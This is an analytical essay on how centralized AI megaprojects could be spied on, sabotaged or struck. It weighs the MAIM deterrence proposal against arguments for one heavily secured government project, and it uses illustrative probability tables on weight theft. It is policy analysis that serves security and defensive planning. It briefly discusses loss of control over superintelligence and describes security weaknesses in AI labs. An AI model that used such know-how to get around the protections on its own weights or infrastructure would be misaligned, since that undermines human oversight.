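# The vulnerability of centralized AI megaprojects to espionage, sabotage and attack

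## What a centralized AI project is and how it can be attacked

A centralized AI project, or AI megaproject, gathers a large share of a country's AI chips, researchers and electric power under one management, often on one or a few sites. Supporters hope it would reach very capable AI before a rival country does, but critics note that it would also give the rival a single target to watch, infiltrate or strike. In the United States, the chips still belong mostly to competing private companies. Several of these companies already run campuses that can draw as much electricity as a large city, and the debate about a national project starts from those campuses.

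### What a training run needs

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. To train it, chips run examples through the model, measure the error in its output, adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeat this for weeks or months. Nearly all the expense is in training, and someone who copies the finished weights can run the model without paying for it.

"Compute" is the processing power of AI chips, either the amount installed in a building or the amount used for a particular task. A frontier training run, meaning one at or near the limit of what any developer can do, takes a lot of it. Epoch AI, a research group that measures the AI industry, estimates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took around 500 trillion trillion operations. A 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to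 do that many. The compute used for frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year.

The project first needs many chips. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on a cluster of 25,000 Nvidia chips, and Grok 4 took roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's later and much faster H100s. The project also needs a network, because the chips all work on the same list of numbers and have to keep exchanging results, so engineers pack them close together. One standard Nvidia cabinet, a little over two meters tall, holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts. That is about ten times what a cabinet in an ordinary data center uses, and enough for a hundred American homes.

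Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and large machines outside the building release it into the air. Companies take power from the grid, from new plants beside the campus, or from both. The project also needs researchers to design the training run, who need not live near the chips, and engineers to keep the hardware running. Builders come before both, and about 3,000 workers were on the site of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025.

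Centralized AI projects are built in one place mainly because of power. A gigawatt is hard to find, so companies build where they find one. Being close to users hardly matters, because a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to get from Texas to New York, while a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer. A single big campus also needs only one round of permits, instead of a separate round for each of five smaller campuses, and it avoids long-distance links between sites, any of which could fail during a run.

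Companies also have a reason to spread training across several sites, because they can then use spare power wherever it is available, and methods for training one model this way exist. In November 2025, Epoch AI's best guess was that single-site training would remain the norm for two years, though it called this "far from clear".

### How large the campuses are

The size of an AI data center is usually measured by IT power, the electrical capacity its computing hardware needs, excluding cooling. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, xAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, first with about 946 megawatts. The November update of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked the campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, first with about 1,037 megawatts, Colossus 2 second, and Stargate Abilene third with 824 megawatts. For comparison,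 the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

Epoch bases these estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and about four in five fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The gap between first and second place is under 10%, so their order is uncertain. In November, Epoch still ranked Colossus 2 as the largest by computing capacity, as opposed to power. The growth is much clearer than the ranking. The record was 237 megawatts in August 2024, and Epoch estimates that it has doubled about every ten months since. The largest campus now under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,260 megawatts in 2028.

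### One site, one organization, one country

People who talk about "concentrated" AI can mean any of three things, and the dangers differ.

"Centralized" can mean that many chips are in one place. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or an operator and are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, whether or not a network connects them. A single campus can also have several users. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), SpaceXAI (xAI's name since it became part of Musk's rocket company) owns the chips at that site and shares their use with Anthropic and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

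Centralization can also mean that one organization controls a great deal of compute, wherever the chips are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI owned very few of them and rented from Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies. It split the total about evenly between research and serving its users. Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the same estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that roughly 500,000 of those were on the Indiana campus, so even a company with one of the world's largest sites kept more than half of its compute elsewhere.

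Centralization can also mean that the chips are in one country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Ownership is about as concentrated, with five American companies holding 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. This compute is not pooled nationally, since the five companies are rivals and much of it is used for work unrelated to frontier models. The five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply.

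Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. If 72% of those went to the United States, the American stock was around 14 million. The Colossus 2 campus held about 1.1 million in August 2026. Pooling the country's chips would therefore take a dozen or so campuses of that size, and a project on a single campus would leave out most of the country's chips.

Growth in computing capacity does not obviously change this. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site doubles every seven months, and the world's stock tripled in 2025, which is nearly the same pace. A government could still put its most important training run on one campus, and most of the worry is about that kind of project.

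Different kinds of concentration are vulnerable to different attacks. A missile hits one site, while an intruder who gets into an organization's internal systems may reach everything it runs, even machines in other states or countries. An embargo or a cut in chip supplies affects a whole country.

### Where the idea of a national project comes from

The best-known official proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress set up in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved, was submitted on November 19 and made 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The Commission defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and that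 would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This is close to what other writers mean by superintelligence.

The commission recommended that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also recommended that Congress have the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the top priority in the system that puts defense orders ahead of others. The recommendation does not name a site or call for companies to move their chips. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who put the idea forward, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies, with the details left to the executive branch. He said the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project had also been contracts with industry. The Manhattan Project did its main work at separate sites in Tennessee, New Mexico and Washington State.

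The picture of everything in one place comes more from the proposal's critics. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue against the Commission's idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They imagine a government using emergency powers to channel chips into a desert compound full of top researchers, in plain view of satellites and open to attack before the work is finished.

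That goes well beyond the Commission's text. It is a fair guess at where a race might lead, since companies have been building gigawatt campuses without any such instructions. Still, an objection to the compound does not necessarily apply to the contracts, because a program of contracts could put one organization in charge and leave the chips spread across twenty sites.

### Four kinds of hostile act

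Most of the actions that Hendrycks and colleagues say a state might take against a rival's AI project fall into four classes. Espionage means secretly taking information, such as plans, research results or the model's weights. Covert sabotage is tampering that slows the project or makes its model worse, ideally without the victim realizing that anyone interfered. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment. An overt cyberattack uses computers to disrupt the project in a way the victim cannot miss. A kinetic attack uses physical force, such as a drone, a missile or a bomb.

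The paper ranks these acts on an escalation ladder as part of its argument about deterrence. It puts the theft of model weights on the same rung as covert sabotage, above ordinary spying. For the question of concentration, theft fits better with espionage, because the thief takes a copy and the owner's project continues.

### Theft needs one site, destruction needs most of them

Suppose, for illustration, that each site holding a project's weights has a 5% chance of being broken into over the life of the project, and that break-ins at different sites are independent. A thief needs to break into only one site to steal the weights. With ten sites, the chance that none is broken into is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of theft is about 40%, compared with 5% for a single site.

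Spreading the project across more sites makes it harder to destroy. Suppose compute is divided equally among the sites and each successful strike disables one whole site, with no site hit twice. One strike would then destroy a one-site project, while two strikes would leave a ten-site project with 80% of its compute.

| Sites, each holding the weights | Chance that the weights are stolen | Compute left after two successful strikes |
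|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | none |
| 2 | about 10% | none |
| 5 | about 23% | 60% |
| 10 | about 40% | 80% |

By the same calculation, each of the ten sites would have to cut its own risk of theft to about 0.5% to bring the total risk back down to 5%. Each would need to be about ten times as secure as the single site was, even though the security budget would presumably be split among all ten.

The example leaves out a good deal, and some of the omissions change the answer.

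The largest is the assumption that the sites fail separately. Ten campuses under one management will probably run the same software and share some staff. In the extreme case, where a flaw that opens one site opens them all, the risk of theft for ten sites is 5%, the same as for one site. But the same flaw might let a saboteur stop all ten at once, in which case dispersal gives little protection against cyberattack. Sites in different places may also share power lines, so one physical strike could cut power to several of them. Links between sites therefore reduce both the added theft risk from dispersal and the protection it gives against sabotage and attack.

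The example also assumes that the sites with chips are the same sites that hold the weights, which need not be true. A project with ten equal sites that kept its weights on only three of them would face a theft risk of about 14%, and two strikes would still leave it with 80% of its compute. It is less clear how useful the other seven sites would be, because a chip can neither train nor run a model without holding at least part of the weights. Backups, by contrast, add to the theft risk. A one-site project that wants its weights to survive a bombing has to store a copy somewhere else, and that copy could also be stolen.

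The 5% figure is unlikely to stay the same as a site grows. A country's only important site would attract more effort from foreign intelligence services than one of ten would, but it would also have more guards. It would need more builders and suppliers too, and Epoch AI points out that gigawatt-scale construction already involves thousands of people from several organizations, which makes it hard to vet everyone.

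Covert sabotage does not fit neatly on either side of the table. If ten sites train one model together, their results all go into the same weights, so bad results from one site could spoil the whole run. In that case a saboteur, like a thief, needs access to only one site.

If strikes destroy two of a project's ten sites, the project may keep 80% of its chips but not progress at 80% of its earlier speed. It will only slow down if the surviving sites can continue the training run together, but if the run depended on what was lost, they may have to wait until someone rebuilds it.

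## The case that mutual vulnerability deters a race

A government may decide not to start a large AI project if rivals can wreck it. Hendrycks and colleagues based their March 2025 strategy on this idea. They argue that the major powers can already sabotage each other's AI projects, that this deters all of them from seeking sole control of advanced AI, and that staying vulnerable is in their interest. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War, when neither superpower dared to launch its nuclear missiles because the other would have launched its own in reply.

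### Why rivals would not wait

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, published by the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, explains why a state that builds superintelligence threatens other states whether or not it keeps control of it. A state that keeps control can undermine its rivals' security, and one that loses control puts everyone's security at risk, including its own. So a rival can decide that it wants the project stopped without guessing which will happen.

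Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country that controls a superintelligence to gain power over others by developing "superweapons". AI scientists might invent missile defenses that neutralize another country's nuclear forces, for instance, or cyberweapons that disable nearly everything at once. The pace of development matters more than the particular weapon. A state that fields new weapons faster than anyone can copy them would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist its aims. Promises of good behavior would do little to reassure rivals. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) observe that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance of peaceful use.

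The lead could also widen suddenly through what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. Wildeford and Delaney, two critics of the theory, estimate in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was only about six months behind the United States in early 2025, and they doubt that either country must pull far ahead. But if automated research did ten years' work in one, a possibility that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has raised, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

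Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is well within a major power's reach. A frontier project needs billions of dollars of hardware in buildings too big and too hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have poor security, so a capable intelligence service can find out what they are doing. The best chips come through a supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. A project could fix some of these weaknesses, but only with time and money it would otherwise spend on the race.

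*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a desert compound that would put all these weaknesses in one place, in view of satellites. A government that races from such a compound is betting that rivals who see it being built will accept either domination by that government or a loss of control over the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the rivals would attack before either could happen.

This makes MAIM a different kind of deterrence from MAD. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation, because a country hit by a first strike still has enough missiles to destroy the attacker. A state that has lost a race to superintelligence may have nothing to retaliate with. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) therefore models such a race mathematically as a contest without a credible second strike. Under MAIM, the saboteur has to act before the project is finished, which Hendrycks and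 Khoja compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

### The ladder and the measures meant to steady it

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that starts with spying and rises through covert sabotage and overt cyberattacks to kinetic attacks on data centers, which they treat as a last resort. The top rung is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI.

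Escalating one step at a time gives the other side a chance to stop. It also suits an attacker that doesn't know what will work, as David Abecassis points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. They want the threat to be clear enough that nobody has to carry it out.

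They also propose several measures to keep the standoff from turning into a war. One is to build data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people and the victim would have less reason to widen the conflict. Remote siting also makes the threat of a strike more believable, because the attacker would risk less by carrying it out.

Transparency also helps, because a state has less reason to attack a rival's data center if it can confirm that the center is answering customers' questions. Human inspectors from a hostile country would see trade secrets, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might read the code on site instead and report only whether the project breaks an agreed limit.

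One measure is a promise to leave data centers unfortified. It borrows from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against each other's missiles. A country with strong missile defenses could strike first and then block the weakened retaliation, so each side felt safer if neither had them. Similarly, a fortified data center would let its owner finish a superintelligence without rivals being able to stop it, and rivals might see the start of construction as preparation for doing so. The analogy is imperfect because missile defenses had one main use, whereas guards and locks on a data center also keep out criminals and terrorists, and a state could hardly promise to do without them. The treaty also lasted only 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

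Chip controls are the last measure. Governments would track advanced chips, license their sale, and have the chips confirm their location. Hendrycks and colleagues want this mainly to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and smugglers, but the same records would help rival powers check that nobody was secretly assembling a large cluster. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that they can verify better.

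### What is already true, and what states would have to keep true

Wildeford and Delaney complain that the strategy blurs the claim that states will behave as MAIM describes with the claim that they ought to. A defender of the paper, commenting on their essay, conceded that the paper could have been clearer and then separated the two. The defender's descriptive claim is that states can already watch and cripple any project that needs a vast concentration of compute, and have a reason to. The normative claim is that states should preserve this condition as the technology changes, even if training comes to need less concentrated compute or governments start to tighten security around their projects.

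Deterrence under MAIM therefore depends on the concentration that planners usually count as a weakness of a megaproject, and dispersing compute would undermine it. The same defender suggests that states might agree to keep their compute centralized even when they no longer need to, and that a state could threaten to attack a rival's large underground data center while it is still under construction.

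The descriptive claim is well supported on states' capabilities but much less so on whether states think this way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), two philosophers with some sympathy for deterrence, note in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM works only if governments already believe in it. A government that has never considered that its data centers might provoke an attack will build them regardless. Wildeford and Delaney add that the world currently regards training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data center as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms follow strategic realities, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is a fair point about the future, but it is also an admission that the regime is not fully in place, since a deterrent cannot be fully effective yet if it depends on norms that have not changed.

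### Where to draw the line

Deterrence needs an act that triggers a response. For nuclear weapons, that act is a launch, which everyone can recognize. For AI, Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest candidate is the intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems builds its own successors.

MIRI's Abecassis objects that this is about the latest point at which anyone could react. It is also not a sharp line. Each new model speeds up AI research a little more, so a state can approach full automation gradually, without ever taking a step that obviously justifies an attack (a tactic known as salami slicing). Drawing the line earlier, at models that are merely capable of automating research, has other problems. A model trained to be very good at programming will also be good at AI research, whether or not its developers intended that. Its abilities may also grow after training as they attach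 tools to it. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government has to judge all this from a distance.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent can be vague and still work, just as laws restrain people despite using words like "reasonable." American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no one has taken down the American power grid.

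This answers the strong form of the objection, that deterrence is impossible without a precise line, but the examples are easier cases than AI. Everyone would notice if the power grid went down, and a court decides when people disagree about what is reasonable. Two governments that disagree about whether a company's research is 70% or 100% automated have no court, and one of them can't observe the research directly. Making the line more precise also has a drawback. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers disagreed about whether red lines for automated research are a good idea. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger itself.

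Abecassis also finds the argument circular. The threat of attack is supposed to get a state the right to inspect its rival, but without inspections the state doesn't know when to threaten. Hendrycks and Khoja can answer this by pointing to espionage, because they expect deterrence to begin with what each state can learn and do by itself, and to include inspections later. This works as long as AI companies remain easy to spy on. Relying on espionage is in tension with the strategy's other aim of keeping dangerous models from terrorists, since better security against thieves will also hinder foreign spies to some degree. How much a rival could learn from outside, the subject of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, depends partly on whether anyone can hide a gigawatt campus.

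Even a red line that everyone could see would be useless if the recursion were over before anyone responded, which Abecassis thinks is plausible. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections run from months to years, which would leave plenty of time. That may not be enough time if a rival escalates in steps. It would have to notice the recursion, convince its own leaders, try something mild, wait to see whether it worked, and then decide on something harsher. A year might be enough for that, but three months probably would not be.

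They
 offer a better fallback, saying that if the recursion turns out to be too late a line, inspections could support earlier ones with more margin. This comes close to what Abecassis wants, a line at the making of advanced chips or the gathering of compute into data centers. Inspectors can count chips and buildings far more easily than they can measure research automation. But building the megaproject would then itself be the violation, and states would have to give up much harmless AI along with the dangerous kind.

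### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make nuclear deterrence reliable: an unmistakable trigger, a visible attack, a known attacker, forces that survive a first strike, retaliation that gets through, weapons that stay under their owners' control, and a shared understanding of all this. They judge that four of these are missing for AI and the other three are doubtful.

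Hendrycks and Khoja call this the wrong test. MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so states don't need forces that can survive a first strike, and a state may fear sabotage without knowing who would commit it. This answers much of the list, but not the most awkward problem, which is that the victim can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 review of American nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja do not answer this objection directly, and their own example strengthens it, because the kind of threat they credit with protecting the power grid would also protect an American AI project from sabotage.

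An anonymous saboteur could get around it. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early attacks to signal that the rival has crossed a line, and an unexplained crash in a training run doesn't signal anything. Moving up the ladder therefore makes the message clearer but the threat less believable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI may get so good at finding and fixing software flaws that cyberattacks on a well-run project stop working. Missiles would then be the only threat left, and a state might fire them at a data center because it wrongly believed that a dangerous training run was inside.

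The example of Iran also does not settle whether mutual vulnerability would deter a race, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A deterrence regime between the United States and China would require each to attack, or credibly threaten to attack, a nuclear-armed country.

Three researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, argued within days of the strategy's publication that its threat was not credible. One of them, Mazarr, restated the case in an early 2026 essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's soil without using nuclear weapons. This argument is persuasive for the American AI industry as a whole, but much less so for a project that has put its chips, staff and power on one site. The threat therefore becomes more believable as a country centralizes,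 and it would be weaker against a program of contracts spread over twenty campuses than against the desert compound.

Mazarr also doubts that the two governments see the AI competition as MAIM requires. American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay ahead, while by most accounts Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which deploying AI matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr's former co-author Karl Mueller departs further from MAIM. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make the AI industry more resilient, which is close to the opposite of agreeing to leave it exposed. The dispute continued in October, when *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cited Hendrycks and colleagues and MIRI for their different views.

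### Whether the threat is itself aggression

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state trying to gain total dominance is the coercive one, and that a state threatening to stop it is defending itself.

Most people would probably side with Hendrycks and Khoja if a government had announced that it was building a superintelligence to rule its rivals, but real cases will be less clear. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and those companies describe it as a way to cure diseases and sell better products. A foreign government would have to decide alone, from incomplete intelligence, that a commercial research program had become a bid for domination, and then attack it in peacetime.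 The attack would be unilateral even if the government called it self-defense.

Rehman and colleagues fear that such judgments would go wrong. With no clear moment of danger, each side would watch the other with near-paranoid attention, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race. They argue that states would fear a rival's superintelligence even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections should calm them somewhat. They are right that the fear comes first, but the doctrine may still do harm, because it asks states to prepare attacks on one another's data centers and to refrain from protecting their own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that they cannot say whether the danger of nuclear escalation is greater under deterrence or in an open race.

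### What a racing state stands to lose

The hardest objection comes from Rehman and colleagues, who argue that the threat might not deter even if it is believable and the line is clear. A state would lose its AI project whether it gave the project up or carried on and was attacked, so it may as well carry on and hope it isn't attacked.

The arithmetic of a nuclear first strike, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* sets out for comparison, shows how much depends on this. An attacker gains V with probability π, suffers damage D with probability 1 − π, and pays a cost I in either case. If waiting is worth nothing either way, attacking pays only when V is larger than

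(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Credible retaliation makes D enormous and π tiny, so no realistic prize is big enough.

The same formula can describe a state that races under the threat of sabotage. Here π is the chance that the project survives and succeeds, I is the project's cost, and D is any further harm that the rival does if the project fails. On Rehman and colleagues' account, D is about zero. The figures below are invented and expressed in multiples of the project's original cost.

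| Chance that the project succeeds | Cost of the project | Further harm if it fails | Prize that makes racing worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | none | more than 10 |
| 10% | 2 (after paying for protection) | none | more than 20 |
| 1% | 1 | none | more than 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 50 | more than 460 |

If a project cost a trillion dollars, a prize worth 100 times that would equal roughly one year of the world's economic output. Someone who believes that superintelligence brings lasting power over every other country would value it even more highly. Sabotage that only destroys the project therefore has to be nearly certain to work to deter them, and Abecassis doubts that it comes close. Developers save copies of a model during training and can restore one from before the tampering. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games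 he has seen, the United States and China sabotage each other freely and both keep making progress, only more slowly.

Only the bottom row of the table looks like deterrence, because it involves threats to something other than the project. Abecassis draws the same distinction in terms of deterrence theory, arguing that MAIM begins as denial, which makes an act likely to fail, and has to become punishment, which makes the actor regret it. Punishment requires actions at the top of the escalation ladder, where the danger of a general war is greatest.

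A state that takes loss of control seriously, however, will value the prize less or not want it at all. Leaders also don't follow a formula when they take risks, and Abecassis grants that a cautious government might forgo a huge investment that would probably fail. Waiting is tolerable if the rival is also holding back but frightening otherwise.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. It would push that state toward less dangerous methods, since the threats would target the riskiest ones. The state would also have to divert money from research to protection. If it fortified its sites and ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. They also say that no state would persist under this pressure, but they give little reason for this beyond the strength of the response, which is the point in dispute.

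Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum successfully defend something more modest than deterrence, a way to slow a race and get some warning of where it is going. They think the delay could be valuable if people used it to make AI safer, but they do not expect it to be permanent. Chips and training methods improve even when nobody is allowed to build a bigger cluster, so a project may eventually be able to pass today's frontier without a giant data center that others could threaten.

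## The case for one heavily secured project

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI data centers to stay exposed so that no government dares to race. But other writers think the race has already started, so they want the United States to move its most advanced AI work into a project that the government backs and guards about as closely as nuclear weapons. On this view, private AI companies are already an easy target for foreign intelligence services, so a megaproject would not create a new one.

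In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known version of the argument in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*.

### What a spy could take

Aschenbrenner did not think it mattered much in 2024 if spies stole a model's weights, which would have been GPT-4's. He fears the theft of a later model that could start an intelligence recursion, because a country far behind could then start one too, and the leader would lose its advantage. He thinks this would make everyone less safe, because a country that leads by only a month or two can't spend an extra six months on safety, as it could with a lead of a year or two.

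A spy could also take algorithmic secrets, the methods that make training work or make it cheaper. Aschenbrenner guessed that these could be worth as much as having a cluster 10 to 100 times larger. They need protection years before the weights do, because companies are inventing the methods now, and an expert can steal one just by remembering it. By his account, thousands of people had access to such secrets in 2024, but probably only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough, which is few enough to vet and watch closely.

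### Why he thinks companies would fail

Competition is part of the problem, because a company that slows its research by 10% to protect its secrets falls behind competitors that don't. The country would be much better off with research that runs at 90% speed and stays secret than with full-speed research that a rival country copies immediately. A single project would have no domestic competitors, so it wouldn't have this reason to neglect security, although a security rule that bound every company equally would also solve this problem.

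The other part of the argument is that a government is better able to protect secrets than a company. Aschenbrenner grants that companies could stop ordinary economic espionage, since some trading firms keep secrets that a competitor could grasp in an hour's conversation. He does not think they could stop a powerful state that had made AI its top intelligence priority. Only a government can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the experience of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones. The security he proposes includes data centers with no internet connection, guards like those at the most secure military bases, researchers working in rooms built against eavesdropping, and regular test attacks by the NSA.

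He reports one expert's estimate that China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private effort, and that only something like a government project would bring the chance down to single digits. This is the most important number in the argument, and he does not name the expert. He admits that the government's own record is mixed, and his list of successful spying operations includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government.

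### What Gladstone's interviews found

The fullest plan for such a project is *America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025 by Jeremie and Edouard Harris's company, Gladstone AI. Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 people over the course of a year, including AI researchers, intelligence officers, former special forces soldiers and data center builders. They blacked out many passages before publication.

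Their interviewees described weak security nearly everywhere. A former defense official thought that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs, and a researcher said that colleagues joked about being "the leading Chinese AI lab". A former OpenAI researcher described serious flaws that management had known about for months and not fixed. In November 2024 the Harrises toured a data center with former special forces soldiers, who found it well protected in some respects and poorly in others. The Harrises noted that efforts to set security standards had concentrated on theft and paid much less attention to attacks meant to disable a site. Many of the parts in American data centers come from China, and moving that production elsewhere would take years.

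Staff are harder to secure than buildings. Well over half of the researchers at one leading lab were born abroad, according to a senior researcher there, and former intelligence officers said that China's government pressures people with relatives or property in China. The project would therefore lose some of its best researchers if vetting were strict. The Harrises want faster background checks and a larger version of the program that lets American national laboratories hire foreigners.

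This evidence is hard to weigh because the sources are anonymous, and people who spent their careers in espionage may see it everywhere. Their claim that spies are inside every lab is a judgment without published proof. But the complaints about careless security came largely from the labs' own staff, who had less reason to exaggerate. Some of them also said security had improved over the past year.

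The Harrises conclude that the project needs a new data center. Several teams were studying whether builders could upgrade an existing one to the required standard, roughly Security Level 5 (SL5), the top of RAND's scale for protecting model weights. Their preliminary answer was no. The Harrises also propose funding the project partly with private investment. Cloud companies were expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI, and the project would cost well over that each year.

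Their best argument for guarding a site against attack as well as theft is that an attack can make theft easier. If a rival wrecks the project's secure data center, the project must either stop or carry on somewhere less secure, where its model is easier to steal. But this also counts against relying on one site, because to prepare for such an attack, the project needs a second site just as secure as the first and has to pay for both.

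### The premises

Put together, the case for one locked-down project needs all of the following to be true.

| Premise | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The first country to build superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage | How much AI speeds up AI research |
| Rival states will therefore make theft and sabotage a top priority | What their leaders believe about AI |
| Private companies cannot withstand such an effort | How far company security can improve |
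| A government-backed project can | Whether SL5 is achievable at the scale of a gigawatt campus |
| The government can protect one project much better than several | Whether concentration makes theft and covert sabotage easier or harder |
| The project can survive attempts to stop it | Whether it can be hidden, hardened or quickly rebuilt |
| Pooling does not provoke more attacks than the extra security prevents | How a rival would react to seeing it |

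Aschenbrenner and the Harrises mostly argue that companies are weak at security and governments are strong at it. They offer much less support for the claim that the government could not protect three companies as well as it could protect one project. Without that claim, they have shown only that AI companies need better security, which most of their critics would accept.

Some invented figures, loosely based on the expert's estimate, show how much each step might contribute. Suppose there are three leading companies, break-ins are independent, and "probably" means 60%.

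| Arrangement | Chance of theft from each | Chance that at least one model is stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies with their own security | 60% | about 94% |
| Three companies, each with the best government security | 8% | about 22% |
| Three companies sharing government security that is spread thin | 15% | about 39% |
| One project with the best government security | 8% | 8% |

Most of the improvement comes from the security, and merging the companies adds a smaller gain. That gain disappears if the single project attracts enough extra spying to raise its risk from 8% to above 22%. The comparison also treats all three models as equally valuable, although a thief would get less from the company in third place.

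### Whether one project means one perimeter

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, carefully compares the alternatives in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Forethought accepts that one project would probably be more secure, other things being equal, because it would have fewer separate systems to defend, closer links with the government and a bigger budget than any one company.

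Other things may not be equal, however. Some openings for an attacker, such as separate security systems, multiply with the number of projects, but others grow with the number of people and buildings, so a single project bigger than all the companies combined could be easier to get into. Spies would also try harder, and they might start sooner, before the defenses were ready. Forethought concludes that the weights would be harder to steal but the motive to steal them would be stronger, and does not know which matters more. It is more hopeful about keeping out terrorists and weaker states, since stronger security would stop them whatever their motives. China, the country the project is mainly supposed to keep out, is also the most able to respond by trying harder.

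A single perimeter also conflicts with how AI companies use their models. Aschenbrenner points out that the data centers that run a finished model will probably be larger than those that trained it, and that they hold the same weights and need the same protection. The Harrises want to repay the project's investors by selling some of its models. If the project sold its best model to the public, it would have to put the weights in many places or serve everyone from a few guarded campuses. A single perimeter would be much more plausible if the project kept its best model to itself, but it would then have little to sell.

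Companies may not need to merge to get this level of protection. In the talk *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force described a cross-industry group of about 40 people that aims to make SL5 available to American labs within three years. If the group succeeds, the claim that only one project can be safe will be much weaker.

Aschenbrenner's main historical example also supports secrecy more than merging. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction. German scientists had mismeasured graphite and, without Fermi's results to check against, pursued heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their bomb project. Fermi kept this secret while working at a university, two years before the Manhattan Project began.

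### How a rival would respond

Everyone the Harrises asked agreed that the United States could not hide such a project from China. The Harrises therefore expect China to speed up its own work and to disrupt the American project in any way it can. They accept this because they believe China is already doing nearly as much as it could.

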